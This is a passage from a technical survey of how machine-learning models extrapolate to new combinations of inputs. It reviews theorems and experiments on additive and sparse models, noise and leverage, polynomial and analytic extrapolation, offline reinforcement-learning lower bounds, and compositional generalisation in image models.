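can extrapolate to the new joint distribution if the covariance of the features is "well-conditioned", which roughly means that no combination of the features is nearly constant. The component functions f₁, f₂ and so on can be arbitrary. Two-layer neural networks have no such guarantee without further assumptions.

A calculation with two inputs shows why the correlation matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the errors in the two fitted components, each with its average removed, and let v₁ and v₂ be their variances. Suppose that in the training data no function of x₁ has a correlation stronger than ρ with any function of x₂. The errors can partly cancel in training, but the mean squared training error is still at least (1 − ρ)(v₁ + v₂). On the test distribution the errors may reinforce each other, but the mean squared error is at most 2(v₁ + v₂). The test error is therefore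 at most 2/(1 − ρ) times the training error, which is a factor of 20 if ρ = 0.9 and 200 if ρ = 0.99. (An overall offset adds the same amount to the training and test errors, so it doesn't affect the bound.) If ρ = 1, the errors can cancel completely in training, so there is no bound.

The correlation between the raw inputs can understate ρ. If we number the frames and fabrics in the two-block example from 1 to 4, their correlation across the eight known chairs is 0.8, which looks tolerable. But ρ is 1, because the function "is the number above 2?" has the same value for the frame and the fabric of every known chair. This can't happen with jointly Gaussian inputs, because no transformation of either one can strengthen their correlation.

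Sums are only one way to combine components. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider targets of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …)

In their main example, z₁ and z₂ list the position, shape, size and colour of two simple figures called sprites. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ each draw one sprite, and C lays one drawing over the other. They prove that a model that matches the target on the training support also matches it on new combinations, under these conditions:

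- The model uses the same C as the target, and the functions are suitably smooth.
- Each component takes the same range of values in training as in the test.
- For every value of a component, the training examples that share it reveal that component's output completely.
- The model's components agree with the true ones at one starting point in the training data.

The condition for revealing the component's output, which the paper calls sufficient support, depends on C. If C adds the two drawings, a single training example with a given sprite is enough, because every change in the sprite changes the picture. If one sprite can hide part of the other, each pixel of the sprite behind must be visible in at least one training picture, because a picture gives no information about the pixels it hides. Formally, the derivatives of C with respect to that component, summed over a suitable set of training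 examples that share its value, must form a matrix of full rank. A training set in which the two sprites always have nearly the same position may not meet this condition, even if it contains every possible sprite.

The proof recovers the derivative of each component from the training data and integrates it from the starting point, so the training region must be connected. Two separate regions would leave an unknown constant between them, like the amount t in the price table.

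In the accompanying experiment, Wiedemer and colleagues trained two models to produce a picture of two sprites from the sprites' exact properties. The training set was a cross, where one sprite always kept its base configuration while the other varied. An ordinary network reached an R² of 0.95 on new pictures of the training kind but −0.50 over all combinations, which is worse than always predicting the average picture. A model with a separate network for each sprite and a built-in C reached 0.96 and 0.95 on the same two tests. Both models had the same features and training data, but the cross covered enough of the space only for the second model, which belongs to a narrower class. When trained on a random sample of all combinations, the ordinary network reached an R² of 0.93 over all combinations.

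### Features that may change freely

Some features need no coverage. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a cat-and-dog classifier whose training photographs all happen to have a red pixel in the top-left corner. A photograph with a yellow pixel there is outside the training support, but nobody expects the classifier to fail on it. The paper explains this by sparsity, the assumption that the target depends on only a few of the available features.

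Let the target f and a fitted function h each depend on at most k of n features, and let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses. The theorem requires this many training examples:

m ≥ C · (V + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

C is a constant, and V is the VC dimension of functions of k features, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h in the class that fits the training examples has an error of at most ε on every test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on A. The two distributions may differ in any way on the remaining features. This guarantee doesn't require advance knowledge of which features matter, and searching for them takes few additional training examples. Increasing the number of candidate features from a thousand to a million only doubles the term k log n.

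The proof uses the fact that f and h ignore every feature outside A, so the probability that they disagree is the same under both distributions. Classical learning theory bounds this probability under the training distribution.

Agreement on only the target's features would not be enough. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, the target is x₁, and x₂ was always 0 in training. The function "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" fits the training data perfectly, but it is always wrong if x₂ is always 1 in the test. A learner could choose this function if it were allowed two features, but not if it were restricted to one. Sparsity therefore reduces the coverage needed by excluding such functions, and the guarantee depends on the assumption about k being correct. Users can often check which features h depends on, but they can't check the target's features in the same way because the target is unknown.

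Aaronson and colleagues also relax the requirement that the distributions agree exactly on the features in A. They require only that any event that depends solely on those features and has a test probability of at least ε has at least r times that probability in training. The number of training examples needed then grows roughly as 1/r. This condition resembles the minimum training density that Johansson and colleagues assumed, but it applies only to the features in use.

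Even this version requires the joint distribution of the relevant features to overlap between training and test data. It gives no guarantee for test chairs whose frame and fabric never occurred together in training. The sparsity theorem handles changes in irrelevant features but not new combinations of relevant ones, which the results on additive functions address.

The number of features a function uses depends on the choice of coordinates, and rotating the data can turn a function of one feature into a function of all of them. Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar theorem for functions that depend on k directions in the input space, where the training and test distributions must agree on the directions that f or h uses. This version requires more training data because there are infinitely many directions to choose from. For functions built from a fixed number of polynomial conditions,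 the relevant term grows as kn instead of k log n. For some classes, the theorem gives no guarantee at any sample size, because the choice of direction alone makes the VC dimension infinite. One example applies a square wave, which alternates between 0 and 1 on successive unit intervals, along a direction that the learner chooses.

### Why the convex hull is a poor test

Requiring a test input to lie inside the convex hull of the training data is too strict for a linear head, because the hull contains only weighted averages of the training points, and a linear head can also use negative weights. In the multiplication task, the head used negative weights for (2, 2), whose feature vector lay outside the hull even though the training data determined the answer.

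A model can also fail on a test input that lies inside the hull of the raw training inputs. Suppose the training inputs for the same task are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The test input (1, 1) is halfway between the last two. But the product ab is zero at all three training inputs, so the data don't constrain its weight, and the prediction at (1, 1) can take any value. With a linear head, the training data always determine the prediction if the test input's feature vector lies inside the hull of the training *feature vectors*. But this condition is much stricter than necessary, and it can fail at every new input.

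If the features are (sin θ, cos θ) for each of d angles, every feature vector has length √d, so all of them lie on a sphere. No point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it, so every new input is outside the convex hull of the training set, however large that set is. But a network's success on new inputs depends heavily on the number of training examples.

### Exact features with too few examples

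Aguilar and colleagues measured this with a version of their periodic task. The network received the exact features for all d angles. The target, scaled to have a variance of 1, was the product of all d sines, so its interaction order was d. The training set contained Mᵈ examples at random angles. Cutting each circle into M equal arcs gives Mᵈ cells, so there was one training example per cell on average. As before, the OOD test added a full turn to every angle.

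The results are averages over 100 runs:

| Angles (d) | M | Training examples | R² inside the window | R² outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 81 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 3 | 729 | −0.80 | −0.79 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 3 | 6,561 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 8 | 4 | 65,536 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

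Correct features were clearly not sufficient here. But the last two columns are necessarily almost identical, because a full turn doesn't change the features. The remaining problem was an ordinary shortage of data, which a held-out test inside the window would reveal. The two-block price table is more troubling because its held-out results are perfect.

Aguilar and colleagues put the critical value of M at about 4. The figures show a transition between 3 and 5, and at M = 4 the results vary widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for four angles. An M of 4 doesn't mean every cell contains an example. With random sampling and an average of one example per cell, more than a third of the cells are empty.

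This threshold also depends on the network, and other model classes would need far fewer examples. For four angles, a linear head on every product that takes 1, sin θⱼ or cos θⱼ from each angle has 3⁴ = 81 weights, and 81 noise-free examples at random angles determine all of them with probability 1. With 81 examples, the network did worse than a constant prediction. A model restricted to multiples of the product of sines, which include the target, needs only one example.

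### Interaction order or lack of data

In a related experiment, Aguilar and colleagues kept the exact features but varied the target's interaction order q from 1 to d. With four angles and 256 examples, the OOD R² was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 for orders 1, 2 and 3, but 0.67 for order 4. They attribute the drop to the model class's limited capacity.

The results point to coverage rather than the function class as the obstacle. With 625 examples, the same network reached an R² of 0.99 on the order-4 target, so its class contains a good approximation. With six angles, the R² for order 6 rose from 0.70 to 0.99 when M went from 4 to 5. In the paper's figures, the ID and OOD R² fall together, to 0.67 with four angles, although the paper describes the OOD results as collapsing even when the ID R² is close to 1. The missing harmonic in sin(x)cos(2x) is better evidence that the class can be the obstacle,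 because no amount of data would supply it to a linear head.

A low interaction order can make up for a very large number of inputs. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues used the earlier target, 0.65 times the average of the sines plus 0.35 times their product, with 4,096 examples throughout. The last column below is the standard deviation of the product term, which equals the error of a model that learns the average perfectly and ignores the product.

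| Angles (d) | M | Network's error outside the window | Error from ignoring the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.009 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

With twelve angles, M = 5 would take 244 million examples. The network was trained on only 4,096 and still did well, with an error of 0.008 on a target whose standard deviation is 0.13. It probably learned only the additive part. For eight and twelve angles, its error is larger than the error from ignoring the product, so there is no sign that it learned the product. This hardly matters for twelve angles because the product is so small. The data were sufficient to learn the additive part, which made up nearly all of the target's variance.

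### Sixteen robot tasks out of sixty-four

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar saving on a simulated robot arm. In each task, the robot has to put one of four objects in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, so there are 64 tasks. A neural network chooses the movements from camera images, the robot's position and an instruction that names the object, container and button.

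One training set contained 16 of the 64 tasks, chosen so that every pair of values (object and container, object and button, container and button) occurred exactly once. After training on these tasks, the robot succeeded in 78.2 per cent of attempts at the other 48. After training on all 64, it succeeded in 78.6 per cent of attempts overall, but this figure is only a reference point because no tasks were held out. Both training sets had the same total number of demonstrations, so each task in the smaller set had four times as many.

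By the counting rule, an additive model of three attributes with four values each needs at least 10 combinations, and a model with pairwise effects needs at least 37. Sixteen tasks are therefore enough for the additive model but not for arbitrary pairwise effects, even though the training set contains every pair of values. Each object-container pair occurs with only one button, so the data can't separate the effect of the pair from the effects of that button. A pairwise model could be adjusted in at least 37 − 16 = 21 independent ways without changing its predictions on any of the 16 training tasks.

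The rule counts unknowns in a numerical function. A robot's control policy is more complicated, so the comparison is only a guide, but it suggests that the robot succeeded because the task depends little on pairwise effects. How the robot should grasp an object doesn't depend on which button comes later. Covering every pair would not be enough for a task in which each pair of values required its own behaviour.

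Results from smaller training sets also fit the rule. In one comparison, networks trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks succeeded in 0.8, 23.9 and 82.3 per cent of attempts at held-out tasks. Their loss on the training tasks was almost the same, between 0.0065 and 0.0067, while their loss on the held-out tasks fell from 0.034 to 0.0076. Unlike in the periodic task, performance on the training tasks did not reveal the failure. Wang and colleagues also found that, for training sets of the same size, the robot did better on held-out tasks that shared more pairs with the training set. They see this as evidence that pairs matter, but tasks that share more pairs are also more similar to the training tasks in general, which could explain the result.

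The smallest training set had four tasks. The first used the first object, container and button, the second used the second of each, and so on. Every object, container and button appeared, but always in the same combination, so the robot could just as well have used the button's name to decide which object to pick up. It failed at almost every new combination. Wang and colleagues then continued training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the tasks outside the original four rose from 0.4 to 54.7 per cent. The robot had by then seen those tasks, but training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations worked much less well. The robot had apparently already learned the movements and only needed to learn which word controls which movement.

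A trial with human demonstrations was less informative because the robot hardly learned the tasks. The robot was trained on 9 of the 27 tasks, with three values per attribute. Its success rate was 11.7 per cent on the training tasks and 13.0 per cent on the others.

Another experiment introduced a real dependence between attributes. The robot had to place two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The correct place for the first object therefore depended on a later part of the instruction. Every training set had 12 tasks, but each covered 12, 9, 6 or 4 of the 12 possible pairs of first object and second container. As the number of pairs fell, the robot succeeded less often on new tasks and more often put both objects in the same container. Success on the training tasks went up, probably because each remaining pair had more demonstrations.

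Wang and colleagues also tried a narrower policy, which received only the part of the instruction needed for the current step. It did well on the original tasks with sparse training data, since it couldn't confuse the button's name with the object's. On the dependent tasks, it placed the two objects in the same container much more often than the policy that received the whole instruction. Its input didn't identify the second container when it placed the first object, and extra training tasks couldn't supply that information.

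## Noise, distance and errors that build up

The guarantee from the three conditions assumes noise-free outputs. When outputs are noisy, the model class still contains many functions that almost agree on the training data, and the three conditions don't limit how much they can differ at the test inputs. A model can therefore satisfy all three and still be useless in practice.

### Leverage

Take a linear head with p weights, and suppose that each training output carries independent noise with variance σ². Least squares predicts the output at a new input x as a weighted sum of the training outputs, c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ, where the multipliers cᵢ depend only on the inputs. The variance of the prediction is therefore

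σ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²) = σ² h(x)

The factor h(x) is called the leverage of x. In matrix form it is φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x), where the rows of Φ are the training feature vectors. Leverage is high when φ(x) extends far in a direction where the training feature vectors hardly vary.

In the multiplication task, the prediction at (2, 2) used the multipliers 4, −2, −2 and 1. Their squares add up to 25, so the standard deviation of the noise grows by a factor of √25 = 5, from 0.1 in the data to 0.5 in the prediction.

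The average leverage over the training inputs is p/n, so noise matters less inside the window as the data grow. Outside the window, leverage depends on the features. With the features (sin x, cos x) and training inputs spread evenly over a full turn, the leverage is 2/n at every x. For a straight line fitted to inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, it is about (1 + 3x²)/n, which is 4/n at the edge and 28/n at x = 3. Folding the inputs stops the leverage from growing with distance, but straightening the target does not.

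Badly placed data can make predictions inaccurate even with the folded features. Two exact measurements determine the sine, but if the measurements are noisy and their inputs are only 0.1 apart, a prediction a quarter-turn away has a leverage of about 200, so its noise is about 14 times that of the measurements.

Aguilar and colleagues ran an experiment in which distance seems to matter in this way. They paired their power law, x², with the exponential 4ˣ⁻¹, which has the same values at both ends of the training range from 1 to 2. The logarithm of the exponential is a straight line in x itself, not in log x. With the right features for each, least squares had an error of 12.8 per cent on the exponential, compared with 3.2 per cent on the power law. The farthest test point, x = 10, is 8.5 window-widths from the middle of the training data when measured in x, but only 2.8 when measured in log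 x. If the training inputs are evenly spread, its leverage is about nine times as high for the exponential, which triples the effect of noise. (The exponential's error varied widely over the three runs, so the match is rough.)

### Polynomials outside their window

Suppose a polynomial of degree n stays within e of zero everywhere from −1 to 1. It might be the difference between a fitted polynomial and the true one. At a point x > 1, its size can be as large as e·Tₙ(x) but no larger, where Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial

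Tₙ(x) = ½(x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ + ½(x − √(x² − 1))ⁿ

Inside the interval, Tₙ swings between −1 and 1 and touches these limits n + 1 times, alternating between them. No polynomial of degree n that stays within ±e inside the interval can exceed e·Tₙ outside it. Suppose a polynomial P did so at some point x₀. Stretching Tₙ vertically until it meets P at x₀ gives a curve that swings beyond ±e inside the interval, so it must cross P between each pair of neighbouring extremes, n times in all. Including x₀, the two curves would share n + 1 points, which is impossible because two different polynomials of degree n can share at most n.

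The table shows the growth at x = 3. The last column uses leverage instead. It gives the approximate number of evenly spread examples needed to reduce the standard deviation of the prediction at x = 3 to that of a single noisy measurement.

| Degree | Tₙ(3) | Largest effect of an error of 0.001 | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.003 | 28 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.017 | 873 |
| 3 | 99 | 0.099 | 29,000 |
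| 5 | 3,363 | 3.4 | 32 million |
| 9 | 3,880,899 | 3,881 | 42 trillion |

Each extra degree multiplies the error by about 5.83 (3 + √8). The sine experiment had the same proportions, with a window that ended at π and a test that ended at 3π. SINDy extrapolated the degree-9 polynomial almost perfectly there, but its data had no noise. With noisy data, a learner that knows the target is a degree-9 polynomial meets all three conditions and may still predict very badly at 3π.

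### Functions that any interval determines

An analytic function equals a convergent power series around every point. Sines, exponentials and polynomials are analytic. If two analytic functions on the number line agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. In principle, noise-free data from a short interval therefore determine the whole function.

Any error, however small, removes this guarantee. The function e·Tₙ(x) is analytic and stays within e of zero between −1 and 1, but its value at x = 3 grows without limit as n increases.

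Limiting the size of the function helps somewhat. An analytic function extends to complex inputs, at least near the number line. Suppose it never exceeds 1 inside the ellipse in the complex plane that has its foci at −1 and 1 and crosses the number line at −3 and 3. If the function is also within e of zero from −1 to 1, then at x = 2 it is at most about e^0.25. The exponent is

1 − log ζ(2) / log ζ(3), where ζ(x) = x + √(x² − 1)

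and ζ is the same quantity that drives the Chebyshev growth. Reducing e from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the bound at x = 2 only from 0.17 to 0.03, so data a thousand times as precise make the guarantee about six times as good. Closer to x = 3, the exponent falls towards zero and extra precision gains almost nothing.

### How far stable extrapolation can reach

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies the same problem for functions of many variables. For each pair of functions in the model class, the paper divides their largest difference in the test region by their root-mean-square difference under the training distribution. The highest such ratio measures the risk. For a linear head and a large sample, the square of this ratio is n times the highest leverage in the test region. Identification requires only a finite ratio, but stable extrapolation requires a moderate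 one.

Many earlier bounds instead add a penalty to the ID error for the distance between the training and test distributions. That penalty stays even with unlimited data, so it can't explain why errors outside the window often shrink as the data grow.

Their main theorem assumes training inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. The test inputs may follow any distribution inside a larger box, where coordinate i runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ. The target must be analytic, and a number bᵢ describes how rough it is in coordinate i. With m examples, the largest error in the box shrinks roughly as m^(−q), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for noise, if

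Σ bᵢ(ζ(ωᵢ)^(2q+1) − 1) < ε

and the terms bᵢζ(ωᵢ)^(2q+1) fall quickly enough with i. The number ε acts as a fixed budget of smoothness. A wider box uses more of the budget, and so does a faster rate q. If the roughness falls quickly from one coordinate to the next, the box can even grow without limit in the later coordinates.

If the box is equally wide in every coordinate and fits the budget, the guaranteed error outside the training region shrinks at the same rate as the one inside. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality", but the benefit is only relative to the one-variable case. There, the error inside the training region can fall exponentially as the polynomial's degree rises, and keeping extrapolation stable means giving up that speed. The error falls slowly even inside the region when there are very many variables, so stable extrapolation sacrifices less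 speed.

The guarantee covers only short distances. One test function has 32 inputs and stays analytic until the first input reaches −3. For this function, the formula guarantees that the error shrinks as 1/√m only up to about ω = 1.08, and it guarantees no rate beyond 1.34. In the experiment, the error still shrank at ω = 1.6 and 1.8, so the condition is stricter than this function needs.

The theorem also covers worst-case noise, where every output may be wrong by up to χ. The best accuracy it can guarantee is then of order χ^(q/(q+½)), which is √χ for q = ½. Errors of one part in a million in the data can therefore become errors of one part in a thousand in the predictions. Adcock and colleagues suspect that this loss of accuracy comes partly from their method, since it appears even when the test box is no larger than the training box.

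The theorem's estimators are impractical. The polynomial version requires solving a separate least-squares problem for every candidate set of terms, and the network version uses a specially built class whose hidden weights can take only certain values. Adcock and colleagues therefore tested other estimators, including ordinary tanh networks. On a function that models an electrical circuit with six inputs, the network's error shrank as m^(−0.40) inside the training range and as m^(−0.19) when the test range was 1.3 times as wide. At those rates, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data inside the training range and about 38 times as much on the wider range. The tanh networks that failed on the sine and the power law had to extrapolate much further, to three and five times the edge of the training window.

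### Correct features with noisy outputs

Aguilar and colleagues also added noise to the training outputs of their task with periodic inputs. They kept the number of examples at 4,096 and measured the error against noise-free targets a full turn away. These are the results for four angles, averaged over 100 runs. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of 0.246.

| Noise σ | Raw angles | Learned frequencies | Exact features |
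|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.361 | 0.434 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.354 | 0.476 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.784 | 0.407 |
| 1 | 1.829 | 2.090 | 1.365 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 12.8 |

The exact features gave the lowest error at every noise level. Their error was about a fortieth of the raw-angle error without noise, and about 30 per cent lower than the raw-angle error with heavy noise. But from σ = 0.3 upwards, every model did worse than predicting the average. The same happened with six and eight angles. Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features keep their advantage under noise. This is true when the models are compared with each other, but none of them is worth using at σ = 0.3 or above.

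The network, rather than the data, seems to have been at fault. The linear head on all 81 products of 1, sin θⱼ and cos θⱼ can represent this target, and its average leverage is 81/4,096, so its typical error would be about 0.14σ. That is 0.04 at σ = 0.3 and 0.14 at σ = 1, both well below 0.246. The network's error was between 1.1 and 1.4 times σ at every noise level from 0.3 upwards, as one would expect if it had fitted the noise in individual examples. A test inside the window would reveal this failure, as it would when there are too few examples.

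### Noise that reveals the function

Noise can also help a learner extrapolate, depending on where it enters. The usual assumption is that noise joins the output at the end, as in Y = g(X) + η. In some processes the noise disturbs the input first:

Y = g(X + η)

An example near the edge of the training range then sometimes gives the value of g at a point beyond the edge. Engression, a method that Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2025, uses this.

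Suppose that g(u) = u², that the training inputs run from 1 to 2, and that η has a median of zero and a 90th percentile of 0.4. The learner knows neither g nor η. Because g is increasing on these values, the median output at x is g(x) and the 90th percentile is g(x + 0.4). The medians give the learner g from 1 to 2. At x = 1 the 90th percentile is 1.96, which is also the median at x = 1.4, so the learner can infer that the 90th percentile of the noise is 0.4. At x = 2 the 90th percentile is 5.76, so the learner can infer that g(2.4) = 5.76, even though 2.4 is outside the training range.

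If the noise were added after g is applied, the 90th percentile at x = 2 would be g(2) plus a constant, which gives no information about g beyond 2. The method therefore assumes that the noise is added before g is applied, and that g is strictly monotone. How far the method can extrapolate also depends on the size of the noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so in principle it reveals all of g, but only one output in a thousand comes from noise more than about three standard deviations above the median.

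To use this information, a model has to learn the whole distribution of outputs at each input, which ordinary squared error does not require. Engression trains a network T(x, ε) that takes a random number ε as an extra input, and minimises the average of

|Y − T(x, ε)| − ½|T(x, ε) − T(x, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term rewards outputs close to the data, and the second rewards spread. If the network class is wide enough, the average is lowest only when the network's outputs have the same distribution as the data. Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *ANGLE*, adapt the method to outputs that are angles, such as wind directions, by measuring distances around the circle.

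*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* extends engression to new combinations of inputs. In its setting, each training example has only one active input, as when a laboratory has tested every drug separately and wants to predict the effect of two together. This is the cross-shaped training set from the price table. We can identify each input's separate effect from such data, but we normally can't learn anything about interactions.

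Suppose the true process is Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + η), where η again has a median of zero and a 90th percentile of 0.4. When only one input is active, the median outputs are exp(x₁) and exp(x₂). An additive model, exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) − 1, fits these medians exactly, but at (1, 1) it predicts 4.4 when the true median is 7.4. The spread of the outputs distinguishes the two models. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, both can have a 90th percentile of 1.49. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true 90th percentile is 4.06, while an additive model with constant noise gives 3.21.

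The full model, DExtrI, is a sum of one function per input and one or more functions of the form g(β·x + h(ε)), where β is a vector of weights and ε is noise. Its theory shows that, within a suitable class, single-input data determine the whole distribution of outputs for every combination of values seen separately. This result requires the interaction part to be strictly monotone in the noise, so it doesn't cover every kind of interaction. The neural networks that implement the method also don't enforce all the assumptions. Single-input data give little help in choosing the number of interaction functions, which the paper usually sets to one.

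### Decisions in sequence

Errors can also build up over time, even if no single prediction is far from the data. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. A common approach describes each state-action pair by d features and predicts its value with a linear head.

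Du, Kakade and colleagues proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) that good features of this kind may not be enough. Their hard case is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. One final state gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A tree with 30 levels has about 537 million final states, and without a hint the agent can only try them one by one.

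Du and colleagues give each state a random feature vector of length 1. In a space with about ten thousand dimensions, vectors for all the states can be chosen so that the inner product of any two is within 0.1 of zero. At each level, the state on the path to the reward has an optimal value of 1, and the rest have 0. If the head's weights equal that state's feature vector, the linear prediction is 1 for that state and within 0.1 of zero for every other. The features can therefore express all the values with an error of at most 0.1, but because they are random, they contain no information about where the reward is. The number of attempts the agent needs still grows exponentially with H, even if it knows the whole tree in advance.

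The theorem applies when the features' error is at least of the order of √(H/d). Du and colleagues cite a later result by Lattimore and Szepesvári showing that this dependence on the error and on d is essentially the best possible. Removing the error entirely can remove the problem, since an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy needs only a polynomial number of attempts in a deterministic world where the best policy's values are exactly linear. Features that exactly represent the best actions, rather than their values, are not enough, because Du and colleagues prove another exponential bound for that case. Expert demonstrations help there because the learner can imitate them.

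*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) gives an exponential lower bound that holds even when the features have no error. The learner must estimate the value of a given policy from a fixed set of data. The values of every policy are exactly linear in the features, so realisability holds. The data cover all d directions of the feature space as evenly as possible, so the leverage of every state and action is at most d/n. In ordinary regression, these conditions would guarantee good predictions everywhere from a moderate amount of data, but here the learner needs at least on the order of (d/2)^H examples.

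A simplified example with d = 100 and H = 6 shows how this can happen. At each step the data contain 100 kinds of state, and the feature vector of each kind is 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. After each of the first five steps, all 100 kinds lead to a special state whose features are all 0.1, so its feature vector has length 1 like the others. The data don't include what happens from the special state, but linearity fixes its value. If the 100 ordinary states all have value v, the special state has value 100 × 0.1 × v = 10v.

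Suppose the average reward in the ordinary states at the last step is 0.00001. The special state at that step is then worth 0.0001, and so is every ordinary state at the step before. Each earlier step multiplies the value by 10 again, so the starting value is 1. If the average were 0 instead, the starting value would be 0. The learner must therefore distinguish an average of 0.00001 from 0 to estimate the starting value. If single rewards vary by about 1, this takes around 10 billion examples, by the same calculation that set the ceiling for two nearly equal functions.

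Wang, Foster and Kakade name two kinds of added assumption that remove the problem. One is that the data come from a distribution close to the one the policy would produce. In the example, the data would then include the special states and their rewards, so the learner would no longer have to infer a large value from a tiny one.

The other is a stronger condition on the features, called closure under Bellman updates. Whichever linear function of the next step's features is used as the next state's value, the expected sum of that value and the immediate reward must be linear in the current features. Realisability requires this only for the true values, and the example breaks closure because the special state's rewards fit only those values. With closure, errors in the next step's estimate change the current step's target by no more than the largest of those errors, and the regression adds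 a small new error. Over six steps, the errors add up instead of multiplying.

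## Image models and new combinations of known attributes

The counts for price tables were for a learner that receives each chair's frame and fabric as separate inputs. An image model receives pixels and must infer the attributes from them, so it has to learn a good representation from its training data as well as a good head. To test this, researchers choose two attributes, such as colour and shape, train a model on some pairs of values and test it on the rest. For example, the training images might show red squares, blue squares and red circles, and the test images might show blue circles.

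The test has two versions. In recognition, the model names the attributes of a given image. In generation, it draws an image with given attributes.

### Disentangled features and unseen pairs

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested an early hope that disentangled representations, in which each coordinate changes with only one attribute, would solve the problem. It used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder redraws the image from them. The two data sets were dSprites, which contains simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position, and 3D Shapes, which shows coloured objects in a room. The models varied widely in how well they separated the attributes.

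The results depended on how much the training set left out. In one test, Montero and colleagues divided each of the five dSprites attributes into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one combination from the training set. Every model could redraw the missing images, whether or not its representation was disentangled. In another test, they removed all images with a square in the right half. The models had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but none could draw a square on the right. The less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

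A decoder given the true attribute values directly, without an encoder, also failed to draw the missing squares. As in the sprite experiment by Wiedemer and colleagues, the features were correct, but the decoder could fit the training pictures in too many ways. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) examined such decoders and found that later layers usually mix the attributes again. On new combinations, the networks superimposed memorised pictures.

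Recognition has a different difficulty, which is building an encoder that still separates attributes when their combination is new. For *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods and found that disentanglement was only weakly related to OOD performance. But when they supplied a representation that stayed disentangled on the test images, the readout reached an R² of at least 0.99. A representation can look disentangled on familiar combinations and still fail to separate the attributes in new ones. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and new combinations as unclear, and treats attributes that interact as the hard case.

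### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of training images from the number of combinations they cover. In their design, each of two attributes has n values, and each value appears in k training combinations. The grid for n = 4 and k = 2 looks like this:

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
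|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | train | train | test | test |
| Colour 2 | test | train | train | test |
| Colour 3 | test | test | train | train |
| Colour 4 | train | test | test | train |

Raising k adds another diagonal to the training set, so every value always appears equally often. Other properties, such as position or background, vary freely and have no labels.

The five main data sets were:

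| Data set | Attributes | Most values per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites (hearts only) | Size and rotation | 6 |
| 3D Shapes | Size and colour of an object | 8 |
| Coloured MNIST | Handwritten digit and its colour | 10 |
| FunnySprites | Abstract shape and colour | 14 |
| PUG | Animal and background | 60 |

The main model was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch with one linear head per attribute. The training checkpoint was chosen for having the best accuracy on the test combinations, which gave the model an advantage.

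With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100 per cent on familiar combinations but much lower on new ones. Digit recognition on coloured MNIST fell by about 78 per cent, to below the one in three expected from guessing. A likely reason is that each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training. A network that uses the colour to rule out the third digit does well in training, but the third digit is always the right answer on the test images. In every data set, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 per cent.

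Adding training images did not help. With n = 3 and k = 1, Uselis and colleagues increased the training set fourfold, to 30,000 images for two data sets and up to 120,000 for two others, but accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 per cent below accuracy on familiar ones.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. With k = 1, each colour occurs with a single shape, so both heads have the same training labels and nothing in the data separates colour from shape. If the two heads give matching answers, at most one can be right about a new pair, so their average accuracy can't exceed 50 per cent, however many images they are trained on. A repeat on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, is more convincing because it used k = 2. Its six training combinations link all the colours and shapes, yet training on more images of them still brought no improvement.

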